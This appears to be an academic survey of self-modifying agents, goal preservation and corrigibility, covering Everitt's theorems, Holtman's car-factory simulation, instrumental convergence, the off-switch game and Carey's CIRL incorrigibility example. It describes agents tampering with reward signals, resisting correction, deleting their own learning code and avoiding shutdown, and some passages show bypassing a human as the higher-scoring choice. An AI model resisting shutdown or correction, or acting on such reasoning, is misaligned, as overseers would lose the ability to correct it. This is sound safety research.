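|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Refuses |

The numbers are invented, but Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each kind of agent. According to their Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent can do no better than select the utility function that always returns 1. The maximum score per step is 1, and this function returns 1 at every step, so the agent reaches the highest possible total, 1 ÷ (1 − γ).

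Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in a rewrite. The agent ignores rewrites when it predicts its own future actions, and by assumption its observations and scores don't depend on them, so it predicts the same future under both policies. The chess program might therefore make a rewrite that accidentally ruins its play.

By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then however it modifies itself, its later actions will be as good, judged by its original utility function, as those the original policy would have chosen. Suppose the agent were about to pick a successor that would make a poor move after some observation. The agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, so the poor move lowers the expected value of picking that successor. Taking the same action in the world while keeping the original policy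 would have a higher expected value, so an optimal agent would not pick the poor successor. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

The theorem guarantees that the agent will keep acting well, but not that its utility function will stay the same. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as it acts equally well afterward. The theorem also covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. If the chess program never opens with a rook's pawn, it may accept a successor that would play terribly after that opening. This does no harm while the program chooses its own openings, but it could if someone asked the program to take over a half-finished game.

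Everitt and colleagues say it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. The important choice comes earlier, when someone decides how the agent should value its future. A realistic Aneri would judge both jobs by her present values and choose conservation, while a hedonistic Aneri would judge each job by the values she would have in it and join the police. In Pettigrew's terms, Theorem 16 describes agents that give all the weight to their present selves, but it does not show whether rationality requires this.

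### Where the guarantee runs out

An agent can keep its utility function and still fail to do what its designer wanted. The chess program's original function returned whatever reward the software reported. A realistic program wouldn't rewrite this function, but Everitt and colleagues note that it might tamper with the chess software so that it reported high rewards without any wins. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. For example, he cares whether his dogs are happy, and believes they are resting in the kitchen although he can't see or hear them, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of them. His proposal requires the designer's description of what matters to match something in the model that the agent learns, which it fails to do in what de Blanc calls ontological crises.

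A realistic agent may also make changes that its designers would regret. Many learning programs sometimes try a random action so that they don't get stuck with a false picture of their surroundings. These actions usually lower the expected score, so the agent may remove them. It will resist designers who want to correct a badly chosen function. And if the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent may stop the learning.

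Theorem 16 also assumes perfect optimisation. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents whose choices can fall slightly short of the best. Suppose the chess program will accept any plan worth within 0.1 of the best one, and honest play for ever is worth 5. A successor that plays honestly for 38 steps and then loses every game would reduce this by only 5 × 0.9³⁸, or about 0.09, because the discount shrinks distant losses. The program may therefore accept that successor, even though the loss will be the full 5 when measured from step 39.

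A tolerance of ε at the start allows an expected loss of up to ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹ at step *t*, until the agent has lost everything it could. If the program couldn't rewrite itself, and always chose within 0.1 of the best plan, it would still be within 0.1 at step 39. Tětek and colleagues stress that the bound describes the worst case, and that not every self-modifying agent would reach it. An agent that really cares so little about distant steps would also value the loss at only 0.09 at the start. The result is more worrying for designers who added the discount to make planning easier and who care as much about step 39 as about step 1.

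Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than careless choice. Tětek and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, its shortfall doesn't grow over time. If the function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, and γ is 0.9, the agent is never more than 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2 short of the best it could do from then on. But the agent has no more reason to correct the function than it would if the function were right.

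### The price of a utility function

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) tests preservation of the utility function in a simulated car factory, run by an agent that predicts its small world perfectly. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 for each petrol car after that. Electric cars always earn 1. Without further measures, the agent spends some of its capacity lobbying people to press the button later. Holtman adds a correction to the reward function that makes the agent indifferent to when people press the button.

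The agent usually protects its reward function. If it can raise the reward for electric cars to 2 or more before the button press, it declines, because its successor might then build electric cars even though petrol cars earn more under the original function. But it is indifferent to raising the reward from 1 to 1.5, since petrol cars would still earn more and its successor would build the same cars.

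Holtman then considers two hostile worlds. In one, an unstoppable weasel chews through the wiring in the agent's hardware, so no reward function could survive. In the other, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it gives up the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying to delay the button. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent, so the penalty raises the bribe needed by about 5,000 cars. But a large penalty might also make the agent spend heavily on protecting itself from giant meteorites, or pay off anyone who threatened to alter its function, even if the threat wasn't very credible.

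The cat breaks one of the assumptions of Theorem 16, so it isn't a counterexample. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the function the agent selects doesn't affect what happens in the world, but the cat pays only for the function it wants. Alice breaks the same assumption when she cooperates only with an agent whose aversion to breaking promises she can see. If others can see an agent's utility function and respond to it, the agent can trade the function for something it wants more. Holtman's agent still judges the sale by its original function.

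### Stability on the tool view

Theorem 16 requires the agent to judge the future by its present utility function. It doesn't require the agent to have discovered that function, or the function to correspond to anything in a mind. The chess program, for example, has a utility function because its designer gave it one. The theorem assumes that the present function governs the agent's choices, and derives from this that the function is, in a sense, fixed. It has no bearing on whether the function exists independently of those choices.

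An agent on the tool view can therefore be equally stable if it also uses its utility function to decide whether to change that function. Suppose Ann, who set her price at $3,000 a year for each free weekly evening, could take a pill that would make her willing to sell an evening for $100 a year. By her present figure, she would lose $2,900 on each evening she sold at that price, so she refuses the pill. She can reach this decision without believing that the figure was in her mind before she set it.

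But the tool view also allows Ann to rebuild a function that serves her badly. If the function itself is her only standard for how well it serves her, she will hardly ever have a reason to do so. If she has another standard, such as whether she sees enough of her friends, a realistic Ann would protect that standard. She might change her working function by raising her price after a lonely winter, and still refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her friends, because the pill would change the standard itself.

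If she has no lasting standard and rebuilds her utility function whenever she feels dissatisfied, the theorem gives no reason to expect her values to last. She would still count as stable if we assigned her one of Armstrong and Mindermann's trivial goals, which favours whatever she does, but the claim that an agent keeps its utility function is informative only if we can identify the function in some other way.

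For an artificial agent, we could look at the function stored in its code, but Holtman's agent doesn't always protect that function. It was willing to let the value of an electric car rise from half that of a petrol car to three quarters. A formalist would count this as a real change, because it alters the agent's preferences among lotteries. An agent with the original function would give up a certain electric car for a 60% chance of a petrol one (and nothing otherwise), while an agent with the new function wouldn't. The factory never offers such a choice, so the agent had no reason to prevent the change. It protects only the part of the function that affects the choices it expects to face.

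### Instability on the discovery view

An agent that takes the discovery view can be unstable. If it believes that its utility function measures how satisfied it really is, and that being satisfied is what matters, it has the same reason as the hedonistic chess program to rewrite itself. The hedonistic comparison makes sense only on a fairly strong form of realism, because the new function's 10 is better than the old function's 5 only if both numbers measure amounts of the same thing. By the representation theorem, a function that always returns 1 and one that always returns 0 both describe an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so a formalist would see nothing to gain by adopting either.

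Miller and colleagues would say that we were wrong about such a program's goal. If a machine stops pursuing its supposed goal and just increases the number that records its progress, they conclude that its goal was always a high number. Everitt and colleagues would say that the chess program began with a function that rewarded good chess but valued its future by the wrong formula. Both accounts fit everything the program does, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of goals and planners all fit the behavior of the robot that always turned left. With the chess program, though, someone could read the code and see which function the program uses to compare its options.

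An agent may also be unstable because it regards its present utility function as only its best guess. According to Hibbard, an agent can't test a new prediction method with the old one's predictions, so it has to check which fits its past observations better. He thinks it should judge a new utility function by using its present one to evaluate the future consequences of the change. But on the discovery view, a utility function is partly a matter of belief, so past evidence should count as well. That evidence might lead the agent to replace a function that had nothing wrong with it by its own standard. Such an agent could keep the same way of learning from evidence while its function changed, but only if the standard it uses to value its choices already allows for the function being wrong.

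## Whether rationality forbids giving up one's goals

The theorems about self-modification cover agents that judge the whole future by their current utility function. An agent that judges it differently is not necessarily making a mistake. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to think it is, since an agent that makes itself stop wanting something seems to be pursuing its ends badly. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that does this need not be irrational.

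Their target is one part of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive, gathering resources and keeping their goals. People who worry that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity often rely on this thesis because it lets them predict something about such a system without knowing its final goals.

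### The timing problem

Southan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rationality. *Means-rationality* is adopting suitable means to one's ends, and *ends-rationality* is choosing one's ends for reasons. A man who wants to own every stamp ever issued in Peru, but never looks for any, falls short in means-rationality. If he asks whether the collection is worth spending his evenings on for thirty years, and gives up the goal because he can't find a good reason for it, he is exercising ends-rationality.

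Ends-rationality can obviously lead an agent to drop a goal. But defenders of instrumental convergence usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, so they can't assume that a superintelligent agent would choose its goals for good reasons. They need means-rationality alone to forbid the change. The argument that it doesn't runs roughly as follows:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has.
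2. While an agent still has a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve that goal by giving it up.
3. Once the agent has given the goal up, the goal is no longer its own, and means-rationality doesn't require anyone to pursue goals they don't have.
4. So at no time does giving up a goal make an agent means-irrational.
5. So means-rationality doesn't forbid agents to give up their goals.

Ronya, for example, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She didn't turn down any cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had a goal that required her to eat it.

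One could object that Ronya was able to foresee that she would refuse cake if she dropped the goal, and that she would have eaten that cake if she had kept it. Southan replies that she fails to achieve "the goal" but never fails to achieve "her goal", because she has already given it up when she declines the cake.

Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it is usually rational. They deny only that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They don't predict that AI systems will change their goals.

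### Marian and the button

The conclusion is harder to accept in another of their cases, which a critic has slightly simplified. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. She starts painting but doesn't press the button.

According to the timing argument, Marian is never irrational. On the first day she has the goal and is painting, and on the second day she isn't painting but no longer has the goal. The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press. She wanted the wall to be blue, knew that it wouldn't be unless she pressed, and chose not to press. If she had instead needed to buy a second tin of paint before the shop closed, we would call her irrational for staying at home.

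Southan and colleagues call this the *delay objection*. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it makes sure now that it will lack the necessary means later. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. While Marian still has her goal, she can't yet have failed to achieve it by abandoning it. She fails on the second day, when she no longer has it.

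This reply makes failure the test of means-irrationality, which can't be right, because one often occurs without the other. If Marian presses the button and paints carefully, but a storm strips the wall, she fails without being irrational. She could also be irrational and still get what she wanted, if she couldn't be bothered to buy paint and a neighbour happened to paint the wall blue. The right test is whether she took the means she believed necessary while she had the goal, and Marian had already failed to do that on the first day.

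The reply would also excuse too much. Suppose a dying man wants his daughter to have his house and knows she will get it only if he signs a will tonight. He doesn't sign. By the time the house goes to someone else, he is dead and has no goals, so he never fails to achieve a goal he still has. Yet he has plainly neglected the means to his end. Southan and colleagues could answer that their exception covers only cases where the missing means is the goal itself, but then they need some other reason to treat Marian's case differently from the dying man's.

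The timing argument also depends on the assumption that an agent who is never irrational at any particular time isn't irrational at all. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum rejects this assumption in general. In his view, which Andreou (2023) discusses, a person may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum describes baking a cake as a "gappy" action, because it takes time and not everything the baker does in that time is a means to the cake. Similarly, if Marian had a month to paint her wall, she could reasonably take any one day off, but if she took them all off, she wouldn't be pursuing her goal well. This doesn't show that Ronya is irrational, though, because she gave up her goal before anyone offered her cake, so there was no period in which she had the goal and pursued it badly.

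### Two ways to add up the future

Part of the dispute is about how an agent should score a future in which its goals change. It can score every outcome by its current utility function, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents do, or by the function it will have when that outcome occurs, as their hedonistic agents do.

Suppose Marian would want to rest in the garden if she lost her present goal of finishing the wall. Her present utility function gives 1 to finishing the wall and 0 to resting, and the new one would give 1 to resting.

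| | Marian presses | Marian doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| What she does on the second day | Finishes the wall | Rests in the garden |
| Score by the function she has on the first day | 1 | 0 |
| Score by the function she has on the second day | 1 | 1 |

Marian should press if she judges by her present utility function. If she scores each day by the function she has on that day, she may press or not, and if pressing took any effort, she should give up the goal.

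Southan denies that the argument is about hedonistic agents. He says that giving up a goal doesn't have to satisfy anything, only leave none of the agent's goals unsatisfied. This suggests a third rule, that an agent should have as few failures as possible, each judged by the goals it has at the time. But if there is a 30% chance that a storm will ruin the wall, pressing the button leads to 0.3 expected failures, while resting in the garden leads to none. Oddly, the rule would then *require* Marian to give up her goal, along with anyone else whose goal might not work out.

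To avoid this, Southan and colleagues can treat means-rationality as a requirement that an agent either meets or breaks, rather than a count of failures to minimise. Marian meets it if she takes suitable means, even if a storm then ruins the wall. This fits their claim that keeping and abandoning a goal are both permissible. But it puts less emphasis on failure, and according to the delay objection, Marian breaks this requirement on the first day.

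A short-sighted agent could be indifferent to losing its goal for a different reason. Suppose a machine that values paperclips can take either of two actions. Both make ten paperclips at once, but one also makes the machine value cakes instead from then on. The machine is indifferent between the actions if it counts only the next step, but it refuses the change if it counts all the paperclips it will ever make. Southan says that short-sightedness is irrelevant to the timing argument, though some readers thought the argument applied only to short-sighted agents. Marian isn't short-sighted, since on the first day she already cares about what the wall will look like on the second.

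### Taking the means or dropping the end

Philosophers also disagree about what means-rationality requires, and Ronya fares much better under some versions of the requirement than others. Way (2010), in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, describes someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes she must stand in line to do so, but doesn't intend to stand in line. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the ride is a good idea.

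On a narrow-scope principle, anyone who intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it ought to intend the means. For example, someone at a fair may intend to go on a ride and believe that she must stand in line for it. The principle implies that she ought to intend to stand in line, which is odd if she ought not to be at the fair. On a weaker principle, she only has a reason to stand in line. But that doesn't explain what is wrong with intending to go on the ride and not intending to stand in line, because people often have some reason to do a thing and properly don't do it.

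The standard wide-scope principle applies to the combination of attitudes instead. It requires that, *if* she intends to ride and believes that she must stand in line to ride, she intends to stand in line. She can comply by intending to stand in line or by giving up her intention to ride. Similarly, an agent can satisfy Buchak's wide-scope norm for utility functions by changing either its function or its choices.

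The narrow-scope principle implies that Ronya ought to keep her goal if she believes that she will eat the cake only if she keeps it. The wide-scope principle allows her to drop the goal, because she then no longer intends an end without intending the means. The wide-scope principle therefore gives Southan and colleagues the result they need in Ronya's case, without any appeal to when the failure occurs.

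Marian, by contrast, still intends on the first day to have a blue wall, believes that she must press the button to get one, and doesn't intend to press it. The wide-scope principle forbids that combination. She could comply by giving up the goal at once, but it isn't enough that she will lose it overnight. The delay objection therefore succeeds against Marian even on the principle most favourable to changing one's goals.

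Some dispute that dropping an end is as good as taking the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a *symmetry* objection to the wide-scope view. An incoherent agent can become coherent by intending the means, by dropping the end, or by ceasing to believe that the means is necessary, but these don't seem equally rational. If Marian persuaded herself that she would remember the wall without the button, just to avoid walking across the room, her attitudes would fit together, but this would seem a poor way to become coherent. A defender of goal preservation could say that dropping a goal merely to avoid pressing a button is also a poor way. But this argument relies on a view about when it is reasonable to drop an end, which comes close to ends-rationality.

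### Reasons to keep wanting something

Way also discusses why anyone ought to comply with the wide-scope principle. One answer is that a disposition to comply helps us achieve more of what we ought to in the long run. Way agrees with the philosopher Niko Kolodny that this justifies having the disposition but doesn't justify complying in every case. Similarly, a habit of sticking to one's goals may be very useful, but it doesn't follow that Ronya had a reason to stick to this one on Monday night.

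Way distinguishes reasons that come from the object of an attitude from reasons that come from the benefits of having the attitude. He illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which someone will win a million dollars for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin. The prize makes the intention worth having but doesn't make the toxin any nicer to drink. Some philosophers conclude that the prize is only a reason to want to have the intention and to try to cause oneself to have it, not a reason to intend to drink the toxin.

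Way argues that a wide-scope view can avoid several objections if the reasons behind the requirement come from the objects of our attitudes. He gives up the standard claim that we always ought to do what rationality requires. He proposes instead that, very roughly, rationality requires the attitudes we would have most reason to have if our beliefs were true.

The usual argument for goal preservation appeals to a reason of the other kind. On this argument, Marian should keep wanting a blue wall because *wanting* it will get the wall painted, which is a benefit of the attitude and not a merit of blue walls. If such benefits aren't proper reasons for wanting things, Marian may have no reason of this kind to keep wanting it. But she can still have a reason to cause herself to want it, which she can do by pressing the button. So the distinction offers some support to Ronya, who simply changes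 her mind, and very little to Marian.

### Does a goal cover a future without it?

Critics of Southan and colleagues who call an agent irrational for giving up a goal often think of goals as desires. They say that an agent that wants a blue wall will avoid whatever prevents one, including a change in what it wants. Southan and colleagues instead define a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. People drop intentions all the time without seeming irrational, so the conclusion that an agent can rationally give up a goal sounds more natural under this definition than it does if goals are desires.

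But desires don't all work the same way either. Someone who wants to play tennis on Saturday usually wants to play only if she still feels like it then. If she expects to lose interest by Friday, she has no reason to prevent this. A father who wants his children to have enough to eat wants this for them whether or not he will still care about them. If he learned that a drug would make him indifferent to them, he would have an excellent reason not to take it.

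A utility function can represent this difference if the description of an outcome includes what the agent wants at the time. Suppose Ronya gives 1 both to eating the cake while she still wants it and to declining it after she has stopped wanting it. She then loses nothing, by her present function, if she drops the goal. If Marian gives 0 to every outcome in which the wall isn't blue, whatever she wants by then, she loses something by not pressing. Southan suggests something similar when he says that an agent could evaluate the future by its current goal and still regard that goal's failure as irrelevant once it no longer has the goal.

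This makes the claim about rationality more plausible but less general. Means-rationality allows an agent to give up a goal that matters to it only while it has that goal, but forbids it to give up a goal it wants achieved whether or not it keeps the goal, unless something else it values makes up for the loss. The paperclip maker in the usual examples has the second kind of goal, because it wants there to be paperclips, not to have its desire for paperclips satisfied.

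Marian's goal needs authority only over her choices on the first day, including whether to press the button, so it doesn't have to govern a time when nobody has it. Once she has lost the goal, it isn't irrational for her to sit in the garden on the second day. She could also follow Pettigrew and give some weight to her future self's values. On the numbers in the table, if her present self has weight *w*, pressing scores 1 and not pressing scores 1 − *w*, so she should still press unless *w* is 0.

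An agent is freer to drop a goal on the tool view. If Marian's only reason for wanting the wall blue was to organise an idle weekend, she can replace that goal with another as soon as it becomes a nuisance. On the discovery view, she has to ask whether the goal was one of her values. If it was, and she still wants the wall blue, she isn't justified in dropping the goal just because it has become a nuisance.

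Agents may also have reasons to keep their goals that don't depend on means-rationality. Someone who believes that cruelty is wrong has a moral reason to refuse a drug that would make her cruel. Someone whose life would go worse without her goals has a prudential reason to keep them. Southan accepts that both kinds of reason can exist, but points out that the instrumental convergence thesis can't depend on them, since it is supposed to apply even to agents with no moral beliefs or well-being.

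### What rational agents tend to do

Rationality can permit a choice that few agents would make. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asks what an ideally rational superintelligent agent would tend to choose if we picked its desires at random. He finds that it would be biased towards preserving its desires, as Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known defenders of the convergence thesis, had claimed. It would also be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that leave more options open later, but not towards the other items on Bostrom's list.

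A simple calculation shows why preserving desires tends to help. Suppose Sia will later choose between two options, and the value of each by her present desires is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she keeps her desires, she will take the better option, which is worth two thirds on average. If she has acquired unrelated desires by then, her choice will be worth a half on average by her present ones, the same as a random choice. With nine options, the averages are 0.9 and 0.5. The advantage disappears if she will have only one option, or if her new desires would favour the same option as her old ones.

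This supports the usual prediction, but it doesn't refute the timing argument. The calculation scores Sia's later choices by her present desires, as standard decision theory does, but according to the timing argument, rationality may not require her to care about those scores once the desires are gone. A bias is only a tendency across many possible sets of desires. If Sia happened to want above all to become a different sort of agent, she could have strong reason to change. Gallow concludes that the biases he finds give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

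Real agents may keep their goals for reasons that have little to do with either argument. People often stick to their goals even when this looks irrational, as when they continue a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a review of research on such persistence, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2026) propose that it may save the effort of reconsidering, protect decisions from distractions, and keep people motivated when rewards are a long way off. They also suggest that the mind may use separate processes for selecting goals and carrying them out. If so, a person might keep pursuing a goal simply because she hasn't reconsidered it.

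Designers could build artificial agents with similar habits, or agents that evaluate the future by their present utility functions, without misunderstanding what rationality requires. Southan finds it plausible that AI systems will preserve their goals for reasons like these. But this prediction depends on how people build and train the systems, whereas the convergence thesis was meant to cover even a superintelligence quite unlike any present AI. Even if the prediction is right, an agent's goals could still drift without the agent deciding to change them, as Marian's would have overnight.

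## Agents that are uncertain about their own utility function

If an agent refuses to change its utility function, people can't correct it after giving it the wrong one. An agent on the discovery view might behave better, since it could welcome correction as information while keeping an underlying goal that it never gives up. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it doesn't resist when the people responsible for it switch it off or change its goals. Whether uncertainty makes an agent corrigible depends partly on what changes when the agent learns.

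### A moving function or a fixed target

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system trained on labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. Each new example changes how it rates outcomes, and it always takes the action that leads to the outcome it currently rates highest. Suppose that early in training it gives high ratings to mechanical puppets that imitate happy people. It can predict that more examples will lower those ratings and lead it to make fewer puppets, so it has a reason to delete the part of its program that learns from examples, if it can.

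Suppose an agent that is still learning its utility function currently rates a world of puppets at 10 and a world of happy people at 3. If it keeps learning, it will end up producing happy people, so by its current ratings it does better to delete its learning program and produce puppets. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem for their realistic agent, which would turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Designers could try to protect the learning code, but Soares doubts that anyone could trust such protection once the system was able to model and rewrite itself.

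An agent's utility function can also stay fixed while referring to something the agent has to find out. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) compares this to telling a machine to maximise whatever its owner wrote on a sheet of paper and sealed in an envelope. The machine's guess about what the owner wrote can change while its instruction stays the same. Suppose it is 70% confident that the owner wrote "puppets" and 30% confident that the owner wrote "happy people", and that a world is worth 10 if it matches what the owner wrote and 0 if not. If the machine deletes its learning program now, it will make puppets and can expect 7, whereas it can expect 10 if it keeps the program and finds out what the owner wrote. So it protects the program, for the same reason that Ann would give something up for her trial summer of music.

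Both machines evaluate the future using their current utility functions, but the second machine's function includes the envelope. Armstrong holds that when an agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, designers can fully remove its incentive to manipulate how it acquires values.

This works only if the agent can't change what is in the envelope. If its target is whatever its supervisor ends up saying, the learning process is riggable, so the agent can hit the target by persuading her to ask for something easy. Holtman warns that learning agents have an incentive to manipulate people this way, and that the danger is greatest where one correction can make the agent less willing to accept the next.

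### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to maximize a human's utility but doesn't know how good its planned action would be for her. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the act is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0.

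| What the robot does | She always judges correctly | She errs one time in ten | She tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for her decision | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose a robot can act at once or wait for a human to allow or stop the act, which has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to her and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she always judges correctly, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If she errs one time in ten, she allows a good act nine times in ten and a bad act one time in ten, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. If she tosses a coin, her decision carries no information about whether the act is good. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 1, so the robot does better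 to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human to decide is never worse for a robot than acting at once or switching itself off, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act might be good or might be bad. The reasoning matches Good's theorem about free evidence, with the human's decision as the evidence. Even slight uncertainty is enough. Suppose a good act is worth 10, a bad act −10, and not acting 0. If the robot is 99% confident that the act is good, acting has an expected value of 9.8, and waiting for a human who never errs has an expected value of 9.9.

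Confidence matters much more when the human makes mistakes. If the robot is certain that the act is worth +10, acting gets 10, while waiting for a human who errs one time in ten gets 9 on average. The robot should act without waiting once its confidence passes 90%, the level at which both options are worth 8. Not deferring to the human can be the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

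Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot less confident. If its evidence supports 95% confidence but they hold its confidence at 60%, the robot will wait for the fallible human and get 8.5 instead of 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

A perfectly rational human can also make bad decisions if she knows too little. Suppose the robot has seen evidence that the act is worth +10, but the human hasn't and would switch the robot off. The robot gets 10 by bypassing her and 0 by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown for this kind of reason, and that letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such an agent will obey under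 certain conditions, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what she has observed.

The human may also have no settled preference for the robot to learn. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational. If Ann has two job offers she can't compare, she might pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A robot that assumed she had a complete utility function would count one of those answers as a mistake, and would have less reason to consult her next time. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot's model of the human has to allow for incomplete preferences.

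### When the human has nothing left to teach

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's utility only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. In the first example, a robot that could find out for certain whether the act was good would have an expected utility of 6, compared with 5 if it waited for a human who errs one time in ten.

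Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute develops this into a general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI system thinks that people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and people rush to switch it off, so it rules out blue. Making the right product is worth 10 and making the wrong one is worth 0, so if red paperclips and yellow staples are equally likely, a guess is worth 5. If people would make the right product themselves, but less efficiently, shutdown might be worth 6, and the system should allow it rather than guess. But the system can get 10 by refusing to shut down, studying people until it knows which product they want, and then making it.

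If the system can foresee this, it has a reason to resist from the beginning, while it is still uncertain. Yudkowsky also considers making the uncertainty permanent. If the system could learn nothing about its target from people's behaviour, it would have no reason to think that people would serve the target better than it would. And if some of its uncertainty would remain whatever evidence it saw, it would average over the remaining functions. That average is a utility function, and the system would protect it as it would any other.

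This is harmless if the system ends up with the right target, since nobody then needs to stop it, but harmful if the designers chose a bad rule for inferring the target from evidence. The system accepts correction about matters that the rule treats as uncertain, but it resists changes to the rule itself because its lasting goal is to maximise whatever the rule yields. The machine with the envelope would likewise resist anyone who tried to swap the envelope.

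### Mistakes the agent can't suspect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the designers get the rule wrong. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A safe act is worth 1 to the human. A risky act is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on her values, which the AI system doesn't know. But one time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system believes that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky act whatever the human tells it.

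The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, she would do better without the system. Giving her a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to lose by obeying it. Although the system is correctly uncertain about her values, it assigns no probability to having the sign wrong.

If the designers force the system to obey the button, the operator can ask for the safe act and press the button if the system does anything else. She then has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and otherwise gains nothing, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can find a way to avoid the button, the losses return. Rewarding the system for shutting down would make it shut down even when it is working properly.

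Testing the system first may not reveal the fault. One proposed safeguard is to let the human choose every action for a while and to trust the system only if it predicts her choices well. Carey imagines a system that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It would predict her perfectly while she chose the good action and then, once trusted, choose the bad one forever.

The off-switch game shows why designers and robot may disagree. Suppose a robot is certain that an act is worth +10, but its designers know that one in five such robots is wrong and that the act is then worth −10. The designers value acting at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and waiting for a human who errs one time in ten at 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7. They want the robot to wait, but the robot would rather act. If the robot could learn from the record of such errors, its confidence would fall to 80% and it would agree with them. But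 if it began by giving a bad outcome a probability of zero, no evidence could change its mind, because updating multiplies the starting probability and the result would always be zero.

### Can the uncertainty last?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, recommends building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. In an exchange with Yudkowsky published by Astral Codex Ten, he argued that such a machine should begin with a weak prior, one that favours no utility function very strongly, and narrow it down gradually. While it still had something to learn, it would act cautiously and ask permission. It could be certain of a terrible function only if its designers had given all the better ones a probability of zero.

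Russell also replied to the idea that the machine could refuse to shut down and keep observing. He argued that observing is itself an action, and people may object to it, for example if the machine uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line. Unless the machine is sure that observing is harmless, it should announce its plan and let people decide. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring once further evidence is no longer worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain, and then maximises the average of the remaining utility functions.

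According to Russell, a utility function that is nearly right might also be good enough. If people got 99.9% of what the true function could give them, they would still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. But a function can be very similar to the true one and still lead to a terrible result. The reason, given in an earlier remark of Russell's that Soares quotes, is that a system that maximises a function of only some variables will often push the others to extremes. A machine's estimate of Ann's utility function might be accurate about concerts, walks and money but leave out her friends. The machine's advice would be excellent on most days, but if it had complete control over her life, it might leave her with no friends.

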